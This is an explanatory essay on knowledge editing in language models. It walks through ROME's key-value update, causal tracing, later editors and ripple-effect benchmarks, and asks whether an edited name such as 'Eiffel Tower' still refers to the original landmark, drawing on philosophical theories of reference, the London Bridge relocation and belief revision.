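# Knowledge editing ripple effects as a test of entity identity under changed attributes

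## What a knowledge edit is and why it raises a question of identity

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing one fact in a language model's output while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. These techniques are useful because facts go out of date, models get some wrong from the start, and retraining a large model is expensive. Researchers often test the techniques on falsehoods, though, because if a model starts to produce a claim that ordinary text doesn't contain, the edit is almost certainly the cause.

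*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) supplied an example that later papers keep reusing. The researchers made a single change to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then gave it prompts that never mentioned Rome. Given a prompt about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the model had the traveller take an express train to Rome, a journey of roughly 5 hours and 50 minutes. Given the opening "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", it continued with the Vatican and put the Colosseum a few blocks away. The researchers chose these two samples for a figure, so they show what an edit can do but give little evidence of how often it does so.

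The edited model's samples use the name "Eiffel Tower" throughout, but it is unclear what the name now refers to. It might be the iron tower in Paris, about which the model now produces false sentences. It might be a different tower near the Vatican. Or the edit might have left a jumble that isn't about any particular thing.

### What changes when a model changes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a token has at a given layer is its hidden state there. Each layer adds two things to it: a contribution from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a contribution from a small network called an MLP, which works on that token's vector alone. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, and $a$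 and $m$ for the attention and MLP contributions. Then

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

From the last token's state at the top of the stack, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its contributions. They are set in training and then stay the same across prompts, while the hidden states vary with the prompt. So "the model's representation of the Eiffel Tower" can mean the hidden states that arise when the model processes the name, or whatever in the weights produces them. Changing the weights can change those hidden states every time the name comes up.

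Researchers represent facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), although nothing in this machinery looks like a list of facts. To check whether a model has a fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and see whether the continuation matches the object. A knowledge edit is meant to make the model replace the object of one triple with another, here Paris with Rome. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also counts inserting a fact the model lacked as an edit, but the puzzle about the tower comes from overriding a fact the model already had.

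*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit more modestly, as a change in the model's output for one prompt from an undesired answer to a desired one. Any further effect, such as correct answers to related questions, is something the editor hopes for.

There are two main ways to edit a model's knowledge. A parametric edit changes the model's weights. ROME, the method behind the Eiffel Tower example, rewrites part of a single layer. An in-context edit leaves the weights alone and states the new fact in the prompt. In Cohen and colleagues' version, the prompt opens with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact and then the question. "Imagine that" marks the new fact as a supposition, which lasts only as long as the prompt. A parametric edit has no such marker and stays in effect for every later prompt.

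### Ripple effects

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then it is in Italy, and a visitor from Berlin must take a different route to it. Cohen and colleagues call such further changes ripple effects. They treat the model's knowledge as a set of triples $\mathcal{K}$ and the edit as an operation $\delta$ on it. The ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the set of triples that the model must add, alter or delete for $\mathcal{K}$ to reflect the world after the edit. They call the size of this set the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in the city, among many other facts. Giving the musician Prince an extra sibling changes far fewer.

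Relation specificity is the degree to which an edit preserves the facts about its subject that should not change. For example, giving Prince another sibling does not change who his mother is, and one would expect the Eiffel Tower to stay the same height if it were moved to Rome.

Edited models update related facts unevenly. The weight-changing editors that Cohen and colleagues tested averaged between 38 and 66 percent on their benchmark, RippleEdits, and the editor that *SUIT* (2025) introduces still scored anywhere from 0 to 100 percent on a sample of 100 edits, depending on the kind of related fact. This unevenness is a problem because it leaves the edited model between two simpler cases. If every related fact had changed to fit the tower's new location, the model's answers would form a coherent account, and if none had, the model would have learned only one odd sentence.

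### What it is for a name to stand for something

To denote a thing is to stand for it, as "Barack Obama" stands for one man. Philosophers more often say "refer to", and the two terms are interchangeable here. Besides words, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) lists concepts, mental maps and pictures as things that can denote. One can therefore ask what the words "Eiffel Tower" denote in an edited model's text and what, if anything, the model's hidden states denote, and the two answers may differ.

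Philosophers disagree about what ties a name to its bearer, and two views matter most for the edited tower. On the cluster theory, a name denotes whatever satisfies enough of the descriptions that speakers associate with it, with some descriptions counting for more than others. No single description has to be true of the bearer, so speakers can be wrong about some of them. The same encyclopedia's *Names* traces the idea to Peter Strawson and John Searle, who published their versions in the late 1950s.

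According to the causal-historical theory, a name refers to the thing it was originally given to. Somebody names a thing, other people pick up the name from them, and so on down to the present speaker. To refer to the thing, that speaker needs the right link to earlier users but doesn't need to know anything that would single it out.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

Whether the Eiffel Tower could be in Rome and still be the Eiffel Tower is a question about the tower's identity. Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, being one and the same thing, from qualitative identity, being exactly alike. A cold pan that becomes hot is still numerically the same pan. The encyclopedia entry *Identity Over Time* (2005) also recounts Aristotle's distinction between accidental changes, which a thing survives, and essential ones, which it doesn't. A house survives a coat of paint but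 not a fire that reduces it to ashes. By this standard, a change of place looks accidental. If a crew took the tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome, most people would say that the Eiffel Tower had moved. It is less obvious whether a tower that had stood in Rome from the beginning, with different builders and different iron, would be the Eiffel Tower.

The other question, about reference, is whether a representation still denotes the tower when the attributes it stores for the tower change. Answering the identity question doesn't settle this one. Someone might come to believe that Shakespeare was a committee. No man could have been a committee, so no possible situation matches the belief, yet it is natural to say that the belief is about Shakespeare and is false. Conversely, the tower might be able to survive a move to Rome, but an edit could still leave the model with an internal state that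 no longer stands for the tower.

The encyclopedia's *Rigid Designators* separates the two in a similar way. A rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same object in every possible situation where that object exists. The standard view is that names are rigid: when someone says "suppose the Eiffel Tower had been built in Rome", they are talking about the tower that actually stands in Paris. But rigidity does not settle which attributes an object could have lacked. Saul Kripke and Alvin Plantinga both defend the view that names are rigid, but they disagree about whether a person could have had different parents.

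Being able to picture the real Eiffel Tower on a Roman street doesn't show that the edited model's representation denotes that same tower. Readers may assume it does because the move is so easy to imagine, but that ease reflects something about towers, and perhaps about readers, rather than about the model.

(There is a further identity question in this literature, about the model itself. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* compares a model after many edits to the Ship of Theseus and asks whether it is still the same model. That is a separate matter from what happens to the tower.)

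### Three candidate answers

What might an edited model's "Eiffel Tower" denote? There are three candidates.

- The original entity, now misdescribed. Plenty of people have taken Christopher Columbus for the first European to visit the Americas. They were wrong, and it was Columbus they were wrong about. On this answer the train to Rome is bad advice for reaching the tower in Paris.
- Some other entity, actual or imagined. The representation might have shifted onto something that really stands in Rome, or it might stand for a tower that exists only in the story the model's text tells. The directions could then be right, at least within the story. An imagined location isn't enough for this, however. If names are rigid, a story that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome can still be a story about the tower in Paris.
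- No definite entity. Strawson described a group of speakers whose beliefs about "Socrates" divide evenly, so that half are true of just one man and the other half of just one other man. Unless somebody indicates which man is meant, he argued, there is no straightforward answer to whether a given claim about Socrates is true. An edited model that gives the tower Roman neighbours and a Parisian history might be in a comparable state.

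### What the experiments measure

RippleEdits lets a model generate up to 20 tokens and checks whether they include an accepted name for the expected object. The score measures consistency by counting how many of the answers that should follow from the edit the model gives. Suppose an edited model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" with "Italy". The test counts this as a success. The statement is false if the name still refers to the tower in Paris, and true if it now refers to a tower in Rome. If the name no longer refers to either, the statement is part of an incoherent set of answers.

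Even successful edits may be shallow. Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from repeating words by rote, and they look for knowledge in answers that hold up when the wording changes. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asked models whether the new fact was true or false, instead of prompting for the new object. One question was whether the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English. Every method tested did much worse this way, including methods with very high success rates on the usual prompts. *STEAM* (2025) likewise warns that a model can generate the updated fact without integrating it into the rest of what it encodes. If an edit only attaches a word to a type of prompt, there may be little reason to think it has changed what anything denotes.

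The conceptual work on editing doesn't address the question either. Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems, from the effect of a model's background beliefs to the difficulty of editing degrees of belief, and none of them is about reference. The closest is the problem of missing context. An editing algorithm typically receives an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard that sentence would probably want to know whether somebody had moved the Space Needle, or built a copy, or was using the name for a different building.

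Seven searches of preprints and the wider web found no published study that explicitly uses ripple effects to test reference, but none covered philosophy journals separately.

In the nearest experiment, reported in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) edited models that take both images and text so that a photograph of one person would yield another person's name. For example, a photograph of Joe Biden should yield "Donald Trump". They then asked about the person in the photograph without asking for a name, for instance which university that person graduated from. After editing with a method called MEND, the model LLaVA gave the new name 99.0 percent of the time, but it still gave the original person's facts 92.1 percent of the time, compared with 92.2 percent before the edit. When a text-only question asked for the original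 person's full name, the edited model gave the new name 97.2 percent of the time, though the unedited model already had a high baseline of 26.1 percent on this measure. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model still treats the image as an image of the original person, with the new name as a false label.

That reading is reasonable for MEND but fits less well with IKE, which edits through the prompt. With IKE, answers about the original person fell from 92.2 to 45.4 percent, and answers about the new person rose from 40.4 to 63.2 percent. The edit itself also differs in kind from the one that moves the Eiffel Tower, because it changes whom a picture is supposed to show and leaves that person's attributes alone.

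The conclusion also depends on the criterion that an image stands for the person whose facts the model goes on to produce. A cluster theorist would welcome that criterion. Someone who thinks that history fixes what a photograph is of would say that the image shows Biden whatever the model answers. Ripple effects also need a criterion of this kind before they can bear on what a name denotes, and philosophers have offered at least one for language models. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that reference is grounded in the causal history linking a community's use of a word to the thing, not in a speaker's beliefs about the thing. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses a Kripkean argument to reach a similar conclusion about proper names in text that models write. If these arguments are right, a model's "Eiffel Tower" could still denote the tower in Paris even if the model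 failed every ripple test. On a cluster theory, the same failures would be evidence about what the name denotes, because they show which descriptions the model still attaches to it.

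## How an edit attaches a new attribute to a name

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced in 2022, is the method used to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It edits one fact at a time and was designed to test an idea about how models store facts, not for practical use. Researchers now treat it mainly as a baseline for newer editors, but many later methods keep its basic picture, in which one vector selects the subject and another supplies the subject's attributes. If anything inside the model keeps picking out the tower while its description changes, the vector that selects the subject is the obvious candidate.

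### Causal tracing

Before editing anything, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact, in the ROME paper (final title *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) should complete with "Seattle".

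1. In the clean run, the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but overwrite a single hidden state with its clean version, then let the rest of the computation proceed.

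If restoring one state brings "Seattle" back, that state carried information that the noise had destroyed. The indirect effect measures how much comes back:

$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

Here $o$ is the correct object, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ is its probability in the corrupted run, and the other term is its probability in that run after restoring the clean state of token $i$ at layer $l$.

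Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the correct object from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring a late-layer state at the end of the prompt helped a lot, as expected, because the model computes its answer from there. The new finding was a second site, at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring one state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 percentage points lost. Restoring the MLP contributions at this site, ten layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

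From this, the researchers hypothesized how the model recalls facts. By the last token of "Space Needle", the model has processed the whole name. At that token, the middle-layer MLPs would take in a representation of the subject and output its properties. Attention in higher layers would then copy those properties to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them.

### The key, the value and the update

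An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

$$k = \sigma\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a + h)\right), \qquad m = W k$$

Here $h$ is the token's hidden state from the layer below, $a$ is what attention has just added to it, and $\gamma$ rescales their sum. $W_{fc}$ and $W$ are the MLP's first and second matrices, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $m$ is the MLP's contribution to the hidden state.

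ROME treats $W$ as an associative memory, an idea that goes back to 1972. The vector $k$ is a key, and $m$ is the value it retrieves. $W$ stores a set of these pairs if $WK \approx V$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the matching values. To edit a fact, ROME picks a key for the subject, finds a value that yields the new object, and changes $W$ so that the key retrieves that value.

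**The key.** ROME averages over several texts that end in the subject's name:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the name, each $x_j$ is a short random text that the model generated, $N$ is the number of such texts, and $k(x_j + s)$ is the key at the last token of the name. ROME uses 20 texts, each 5 or 10 tokens long. Without them, its overall benchmark score dropped from 89.2 to 86.1.

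GPT models process text from left to right, so nothing after the name can affect this key. The tower's key is therefore the same whether the rest of the prompt is about its city, its height or its builder, and the model has to use a single value for all three.

**The value.** ROME searches for a vector $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_{G(m:=z)}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathbb{P}_{G(m:=z)}[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, \mathbb{P}_{G}[x \mid p']\right)$$

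and calls the winner $v_*$. $G$ is the model, and $G(m:=z)$ is the same model with $z$ in place of the MLP's output at the end of the name. The new object is $o^*$, here Rome, and $p$ is the prompt for the fact, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The left-hand term shrinks as the model gives Rome a higher probability. The right-hand term concerns a different prompt, $p'$, and a possible next token $x$. It gets its own discussion below. The search changes no weights.

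**The update.** ROME then rewrites $W$ as

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value ROME is meant to store and the value the key retrieves now. The matrix $C = KK^T$ summarises which directions the layer's keys usually occupy (estimated from 100,000 token positions in Wikipedia). The superscript $^T$ turns a column into a row.

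The formula comes from ordinary least squares. It assumes that training left $W$ as the best fit to the stored pairs, so that $WKK^T = VK^T$. The edit adds the constraint that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly. The best fit under that constraint satisfies $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$, and subtracting the first equation gives $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

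### A small example

Suppose keys and values have only two coordinates. The first coordinate of a value pushes the model towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome". The layer stores two subjects, the Eiffel Tower with key $(1, 0)$ and the Louvre with key $(1, 1)$, and both retrieve $(1, 0)$, which is Paris. Then

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

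To move the tower, set $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The gap is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (1, -1)$ and its product with $k_*$ is 1, $\Lambda$ is also $(-1, 1)$, and

$$\hat{W} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The tower's key now retrieves $(0, 1)$, Rome, while the Louvre's key still retrieves $(1, 0)$, Paris. The correction by $C^{-1}$ keeps the edit from changing the Louvre's location. If ROME used the plain key $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1, -1)$ in the update, the Louvre's key would also retrieve Rome.

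The edit would also affect a third Parisian landmark whose key, $(1, 0.2)$, is close to the tower's. Its retrieved value would change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.2, 0.8)$, which is mostly Rome. The update can leave the Louvre's value exactly unchanged because this example has only two stored keys and two dimensions. A real layer has to handle far more keys than it has dimensions, so ROME can only keep the total disturbance small.

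### What the essence term protects

The right-hand term of the value objective uses a prompt of the form "{subject} is a". It compares the model's next-token probabilities after "Eiffel Tower is a" with $z$ in place to its original ones. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. A value that put the tower in Rome but made the model call it a restaurant would therefore be penalized. Meng and colleagues call this "controlling essence drift".

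The term protects only the kind of thing the subject is, and only as far as the next token after "is a" reveals it. The builder, date, height and history can change without penalty if the model still calls the subject a tower, so the term doesn't distinguish the subject from many other towers. It also doesn't protect the subject's origin, which some philosophers would count as part of its essence.

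The paper's own samples show drift both with and without the essence term. One edit put Liberty Island, the site of the Statue of Liberty, in Scotland. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL placed Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. The comparison method, constrained finetuning, has no essence term. It trains one layer on the new fact while capping how far each weight can move. After constrained finetuning, the model described the island as a university campus that housed the University of Edinburgh's medical school.

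Another edit made Microsoft the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a Sega racing game. Ordinary finetuning almost always stopped GPT-2 XL from treating it as a game. ROME sometimes did too, despite the essence term. In one ROME sample, Sonic Drift 2 had been a standard for Microsoft Office for years. In another, it apparently remained a game, but a studio called Playdead was now making it. The larger GPT-J did better, and the paper's ROME sample for it still describes a game. The authors chose these samples by hand, so the samples don't show how often essence drift occurs. They also say that essence drift is easier to spot by reading than to measure.

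As the formula suggests, an edit can freely change a person's history. After ROME was used to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model still described him as a scientist but credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, measured this kind of damage by testing facts about the edited subject that the edit gives no reason to change, such as a country's capital after an edit to its head of state. GPT-J scored 87.6 percent on these facts before editing and 50.3 percent after ROME edits, so the essence term evidently leaves much of the subject's description unprotected.

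Some edits are meant to change an entity's kind, and an essence term would work against them. *TAXI* (2024) tests edits such as making a pit bull a type of cat, then checks whether the properties that differ between dogs and cats change to match.

### Whether the key identifies the entity

ROME changes $W$ at one layer. The model computes the key before it reaches $W$, so the same text produces exactly the same key before and after the edit, and only what the key retrieves changes. The edit could be compared to crossing out "Paris" in a folder labelled "Eiffel Tower" and writing "Rome", which leaves it the Eiffel Tower's folder. If this comparison is right, the edited model has a false description of the original tower.

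ROME's formula for the key takes in the words of a name and returns a vector, with no term for the entity the name refers to. Several people are called Michael Jordan, including a basketball player and a well-known computer scientist. Because ROME averages over random opening texts, it computes one key for the name, with no context to show which man is meant. The usual description of the method encourages readers to think that the key represents the entity. Park and Jo (2026), for instance, write in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that the key encodes the entity and the value encodes the relation and object.

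The causal traces also include awkward cases in which one word of the name mattered most. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive lookup happened at "Windows", before the model had processed the rest of the name. Recall of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters depended on "Mitsubishi" and not on "Electric". When GPT-2 XL recalled where Madame de Montesson died, the most important word was "Madame". The model may have guessed a French place from the French title, and in any case a lookup based on "Madame" can hardly identify one woman.

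Even a well-behaved key contains more than it needs to identify its subject. *SUIT* splits the key into a part that varies a lot between entities and a part that hardly varies, and removes the second part before editing. The remaining part is "entity-specific" in the sense that it helps distinguish subjects, which is a weaker property than representing a particular one. Keys can also partly overlap, as the third landmark's did in the example, unlike passport numbers, which either match or don't. Experiments would have to determine how much this matters when similar names share an edit or when one entity has two names.

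The model produces the key only when it processes the name. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits work in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. When a prompt starts from the city and asks for the landmark, the model has not yet produced the landmark's key, so it does not retrieve the new value.

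This suggests that we have no more reason to say the key denotes the tower than to say the name does. It doesn't prove that the key fails to denote it, since people also start from words when they hear a name, and we don't conclude that they can't be thinking of the tower. On the causal-historical theory, the key might inherit the name's link to the tower in Paris. The edit has changed one of the descriptions that help fix the name's reference on the cluster theory, so the unchanged key doesn't settle whether the name still refers to the same tower.

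The distinction between a key that selects and a value that describes is also not sharp. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18 partly because MLP outputs switch from acting as keys to acting as values at roughly that layer. Earlier MLPs therefore help to make the key, which may already contain some of what the model has learned about the tower.

### What later editors changed

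Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). It makes thousands of edits at once and spreads each one over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Changing a lower layer alters what reaches the layers above it, so MEMIT recomputes the keys as it works upwards, and the key is no longer strictly fixed. MEMIT also looks for the closest overall fit, whereas ROME requires the key to retrieve exactly the new value, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains. MEMIT's published value objective has no essence term, but some version of the term seems to be used in practice, since *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists a KL coefficient of 0.0625 among its settings for MEMIT.

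*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects other facts more strictly. It collects a matrix $K_0$ of 100,000 keys for knowledge to be preserved, and multiplies the update $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ chosen so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. Then $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, so those keys retrieve the same values as before, apart from a small approximation in computing $P$. After 2,000 successive edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, AlphaEdit had an efficacy score of 98.9 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for ROME.

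This does little to preserve the tower's other attributes, however, because its height and builder are retrieved with the same key as its location, and the edit changes what that key retrieves. Fang and colleagues describe keys as encoding the subject and the relation together, which would give the height its own key. But the key is computed at the end of the name, before the relation has appeared, so it is hard to see how it could encode the relation. Zhang and colleagues' results are more consistent with a shared key. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit kept 57.2 percent of the unrelated facts about the edited subject, slightly fewer than the 59.7 percent MEMIT kept.

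Zhang and colleagues' own editor, DiKE, targets this weakness. A trained module splits the subject's representation into a part that bears on the fact to be edited and a part that doesn't. DiKE changes the first part and penalises any change to the second, which in effect extends ROME's protection of the subject's kind to the rest of the subject's description. It scored 71.3 percent on the same test, still well below the unedited model.

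Two papers from 2026 move further from ROME's setting. Park and Jo edited masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks and can use words on both sides of a blank. The last token of the subject's name was again the best place to edit, even though text after the name can influence the key in these models. Cao, Wang and Schütze, in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, change no weights. Their method, MEGA, adjusts hidden states in the middle and late layers while the model runs, whenever a detector classifies a prompt as concerning the edited fact. The old fact stays in the weights, and there is no new key-value pair to interpret.

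### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, treats the success of its edits as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests this fact by fact, on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. If tracing finds the storage site, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts that trace strongly to that layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 percent.

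Tracing identified the right token, since edits at the last token of the name work better on average than edits elsewhere, but it doesn't show which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

Tracing is also sensitive to wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris in GPT-2 XL to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how they phrased the prompt. They also compared how the model completed "Elon Musk was born in" before and after a ROME edit that changed his birthplace to Germany. Before the edit, the first sign of South Africa among the ten likeliest tokens appeared at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. This is only one demonstration, but it suggests that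 the model does not reach the new birthplace by the same route as the old one.

A ROME edit that makes a model act as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome shows that changing one layer can redirect what the model writes after "Eiffel Tower", but it is weak evidence that the layer holds the model's representation of the tower. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) shows why with a constructed case, about a different behaviour, in which editing a single attention head works as well as finetuning the whole model even though the behaviour is not localised there.

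## Which other facts should change when a landmark is said to be elsewhere

To score ripple effects, a researcher needs a list of facts that should change after an edit and a list of those that should stay the same. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is not enough to determine either list, because many of the related facts depend on how the tower came to be there, which the sentence leaves out.

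Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower on the Champ de Mars, a park in Paris, and finished it in 1889 for that year's world's fair. Someone who hears that the tower is in Rome could take the sentence in at least four ways. Someone may have moved the tower, or it may always have been in Rome and everybody was wrong about it. The speaker may instead be describing what would have happened if Eiffel had built it there, or using the name for a different structure in Rome.

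| | The tower was moved | It was always in Rome | It might have been built in Rome | Another structure has the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Eiffel's company, plus whoever rebuilt it | Probably Eiffel's company, on weaker evidence | Eiffel's company, if the speaker keeps that fixed | Unknown for the Roman structure, Eiffel's company for the Paris one |
| Completion date | 1889, plus a date for the rebuilding | Probably 1889, on weaker evidence | 1889, if the speaker keeps that fixed | Unknown for the Roman structure, 1889 for the Paris one |
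| 1889 Exposition | The tower stood at it | The tower didn't stand at it, unless the fair was in Rome too | The fair had no Eiffel Tower, or Rome held it | The Paris tower stood at it |
| Country | France until the move, Italy since | Italy throughout | Italy in the imagined case, France in fact | Italy for the Roman structure, France for the Paris one |
| On the Champ de Mars | An empty site, or whatever replaced the tower | Nothing, or something that people mistook for the tower | No Eiffel Tower in the imagined case, the tower in fact | The iron tower, as before |

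The readings differ most in the Exposition row. A model that still connects the tower with the 1889 fair in Paris is right if a crew moved the tower to Rome, but wrong if the tower was always there.

The "always in Rome" column is the hardest to fill in because people have photographed the tower in Paris for more than a century, and any explanation of those photographs requires changing other beliefs. One explanation is that they show a different tower in Paris, which brings this reading close to the one where two structures share a name. The "might have been" column has no settled answers because the speaker largely decides what to keep fixed. As Kripke stressed, people stipulate such situations rather than discover them.

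### London Bridge in Arizona

The "moved" column applies only if the thing in Rome would still be the Eiffel Tower. That may depend on how much of the tower was moved, as the relocation of London Bridge shows. In the late 1960s the City of London sold the bridge, which had opened in 1831, to the developer Robert McCulloch. His company paid $2,460,000 and had it rebuilt in Lake Havasu City, Arizona.

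Only a small part of the old London Bridge went to Arizona. According to *London Bridge* (Larson 1999), a report for the Historic American Engineering Record, the original contained 130,000 tons of stone, of which only 10,000 tons, just under 8 percent, went to Arizona. (The report's opening summary has "ten tons", evidently a slip.) Before the rebuilding, *Arizona Highways* also gave 10,000 tons. Sedgwick Museum's *Devonshire Granite and London Bridge* gives the number of exterior blocks as 10,276, so the average block would have weighed about a ton.

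The Arizona bridge has concrete arches faced with the old granite. Some of the stones are only thin slices of the original blocks, which the builders fixed to the concrete like tiles. The balustrades survive in full, but they date from a widening in 1902 and are 71 years younger than the rest of the old stonework.

Someone who thinks a bridge is its material will say that Arizona has a new bridge clad in part of an old one. *40th Anniversary of the London Bridge*, by Sundt, the contractor that built the Arizona bridge, calls it "a new bridge" that duplicates the size and shape of the original. Other details support the view that it is the same bridge. The workers numbered every stone, the engineer used copies of the original plans, and the Lord Mayor of London laid the foundation stone in 1968. US Customs waived its fees on the grounds that the stones were "a large antique".

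Even if it is the same bridge, the move changed more than its location. Larson's record now has two construction dates, 1824–1831 and 1968–1971, and lists a reconstruction builder alongside the original contractors. A triple that holds only one object would have to omit some of this information. The bridge also crosses a different waterway, a channel that McCulloch's company had dug after the bridge was finished.

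Meanwhile, London built a new concrete bridge, also called London Bridge. "London Bridge is in London" is therefore still true, although the bridge it used to describe has arguably moved. This case combines the reading on which something moved with the reading on which two structures share a name, and a test question about which country London Bridge is in would need to specify the bridge.

### Revision and update

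Logicians drew a similar distinction long before anyone edited a language model. *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1991) separates two ways of changing stored beliefs. Revision incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update brings beliefs into line with a world that has changed. The paper's example of an update is "increase Joe's salary by 5%", where the old figure was correct until the raise.

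Their argument that the two need different rules uses an example that Aravanis (2021) works through in full in *Relevance in Belief Update*. A room contains a book and a magazine. An observer can see that exactly one of them is on the table, but the light is too poor to tell which. A robot then goes in to make sure the book is on the floor. What should the observer believe about the magazine?

There are initially two possible worlds, meaning complete accounts of what is on the table. In one, the book is on the table and the magazine isn't, and in the other, it is the reverse. The observer then learns that the book is not on the table. Under revision, this is evidence about which world was actual, so the observer concludes that the magazine is on the table. That would be correct if somebody had turned up the light and found no book there, but it doesn't follow from the robot's action. The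 magazine may have been on the floor to begin with, and putting the book on the floor wouldn't move it to the table.

Update asks instead what the robot's action would do to each world. The world with the book on the table becomes one with an empty table, and the other world stays as it was. The observer should therefore believe that the book is on the floor and have no view about the magazine. In symbols, for beliefs $K$ and new information $\varphi$, revision ($*$) and update ($\diamond$) give

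$$[K * \varphi] = \min([\varphi], \preceq_K), \qquad [K \diamond \varphi] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min([\varphi], \preceq_w).$$

Square brackets stand for the set of worlds in which the beliefs or information hold. Revision uses one ranking of worlds, $\preceq_K$, based on the beliefs as a whole, and keeps the most plausible worlds in which $\varphi$ is true. Update uses a separate ranking, $\preceq_w$, for each world $w$ that the observer thought possible. For each $w$, it finds the nearest worlds in which $\varphi$ is true, then pools the results.

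Aravanis proves that some operators satisfy all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update and still wrongly put the magazine on the table. Aravanis therefore adds a rule that a change to a world must not alter anything irrelevant to the new information. This rule closely resembles relation specificity and has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which facts are irrelevant to being in Rome.

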